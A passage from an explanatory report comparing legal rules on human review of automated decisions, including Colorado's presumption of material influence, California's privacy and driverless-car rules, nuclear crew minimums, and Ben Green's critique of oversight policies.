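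No one at the bank looked at the flat buyer's payment, so the refusal was solely automated, and losing a flat is plausibly a significant effect. The buyer could ask the bank to have an analyst reconsider. But the buyer can use this right only after the decision, and if an analyst clears the payment the following week, the sale is still lost.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law on automated decision-making takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. In November 2026, the state's attorney general adopted rules on what that phrase means. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, under which a system's output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it gives a person a rank, score, classification or recommendation and the employer reviews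 it before or during the decision.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes that she

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output;
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to conduct her own review;
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

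One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because he saw the scores, but he can probably rebut it with evidence of his review. He cannot rebut it if he simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

Business groups opposed the presumption while it was still a draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow it to the standard in the statute. The objection has some merit because the law requires an output to affect the outcome, and a manager can see a score without changing his mind. But the experiments on anchoring suggest that seeing a score will usually influence him. The employer is also the only one who knows what the manager read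 and how long he spent on it, so it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence.

The last kind of evidence is the weakest because random overrides would also produce it. Still, it gives employers a reason to tolerate disagreement with a system, whereas the malpractice experiments suggest that doctors can have a legal reason to avoid disagreeing with one. A manager would have better evidence of independent judgment if he recorded his own ranking before opening the system's scores.

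The presumption only determines whether the law covers a system, and does not require an employer to review applications well. An employer that accepts coverage can let recruiters follow the scores if it gives the required notices and meets its duties after a rejection. According to Staney, the employer must explain the system's role within 30 days of the rejection and answer a request for more information within 15 days. If the applicant asks for human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI "may not assist". Forty-five days may be soon enough to correct an error in a credit file, but an employer could fill the job before the review ends.

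As enacted by the Colorado General Assembly, the law also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review, even though such tools can mislead a reviewer. An applicant could lose an interview just as easily because a summary left out her best experience as because she got a low score, and the recruiter would have less reason to suspect the summary.

It is uncertain when any of this will have an effect. In early December 2026 the rules were adopted but not yet final, and a court had paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses get 60 days to fix a violation.

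#### The opposite starting point in California

California's new privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day but treat a reviewer's presence very differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

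If a large lender shows a loan officer an applicant's score, Colorado presumes that its law covers the scoring system. In California, the system is exempt if the officer meets the three conditions. This exemption gives businesses a strong reason to employ a capable reviewer, but also a reason to exaggerate how much she does. Colorado's list mentions time, but California's three conditions do not. A loan officer with the right training and authority may still follow the score if she doesn't have enough time.

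### Rules that fix crews and response times

Regulators of dangerous machinery have long been more willing to set minimum staffing levels. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on site for each shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed operator must be at the controls.

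These numbers do not depend on how many alarms the crew expects, so the plant cannot send operators home on a quiet night. The requirement that operators be present "at all times" also covers breaks, which is where the Zurich control centre's roster failed before the Überlingen collision. An inspector can check compliance by walking into the room, but she cannot see whether the operators are paying attention, and vigilance research suggests they may not be.

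A fixed crew size can also become outdated as the technology changes. The commission has accepted a crew of three for a NuScale design in which up to 12 small reactors are run from one control room, after the company tested the arrangement in simulators. This is one of the few cases in which a regulator has tied the number of overseers to evidence of what they can handle.

California sets response times for companies that operate driverless cars but lets them decide how many staff to use. Under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct the cars to leave or avoid that area.

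The 30-second limit addresses one of the failures in San Francisco's power cut, when a surge of calls slowed Waymo's hotline for police and fire crews. It forces companies to plan for such surges. A regulator can count a control-room crew on any night, but it may not find out that a company has too few staff to meet the limit until the next emergency. Cars' requests to remote staff also form a separate queue, and slow answers to them can block a street before any firefighter calls the hotline.

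### Which rules settle a missing response

The rules differ most in what they require when the person does not respond.

| Rule | Person | Time allowed | If no one responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained, with authority | Not set | Left open |
| EU AI Act, biometric matches | Two people, checking separately | Not set | No action on the match |
| GDPR and UK law | Able to change the decision | Not set for the first decision | Left open, but the decision counts as automated |
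| Colorado | Independent, with authority and expertise, to rebut the presumption | "Reasonably necessary"; 45 days for a later review | Left open |
| California privacy rules | Understands the output and can change the decision | Not set for the first decision | Left open, but the system is covered |
| US nuclear plants | Minimum licensed crew | Present at all times | Automatic protection shuts the reactor down at set limits |
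| California driverless cars | Remote staff | 30 seconds for emergency calls | The car must be able to reach a low-risk state by itself |

For reactors and driverless cars, separate rules about the machine determine the outcome. US reactors must have protection systems that act without an operator when conditions approach safety limits. California's regulations require a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop, if its driving system fails. Both outcomes can still cause harm, as when stopped driverless cars blocked streets in San Francisco, but someone had to choose them in advance.

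The laws on automated decisions about people mostly give the person affected rights when no human has reviewed the decision, but let the decision stand while the person exercises them. The person affected therefore has to respond, as people did under MiDAS in Michigan.

A law could require each organisation to decide what happens to each kind of decision when no reviewer responds in time, because no single default would suit every system. The organisation would also have to record its reasons and show that reviewers are on duty during the response window. Under such a law, the bank would have had to explain why it rejected frozen payments after six hours when its analysts were away for nine and a half.

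### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a questionable algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when the algorithm goes wrong.

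The first criticism applies to many arrangements but not all, because some reviewers, such as the child-welfare staff, did tell good outputs from bad ones. Whether people can oversee a system depends on what information they have that the system lacks, and on whether they have time to use that information.

The second criticism is harder to test, since researchers would have to show that agencies adopt worse systems because a reviewer makes those systems look acceptable. But Cigna did make the argument that Green fears when it relied in court on the fact that its doctors made the final decision.

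Defenders of human review can reply that, besides catching errors in a stream of cases, it gives people someone to take their objections to. A flat buyer who phones the bank with a solicitor's letter tells the analyst which payment to look at and brings evidence that the filter never had. The analyst's task is then much easier than the ones in most oversight experiments, because she doesn't have to find a rare mistake among thousands of payments. Abolishing human review because reviewers miss errors would also remove this way of correcting them.

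The reply is a stronger argument for appeals than for routine approval. A right to object is not evidence that anyone checked the first decision, and it helps only people who learn of the decision in time and have the means to challenge it. Green's proposal allows both kinds of review. Before the public or its representatives approve a system, he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. A benefits agency could keep its appeals process and still have to report, before using the software, what share of planted errors its staff caught and how many claimants opened its notices.
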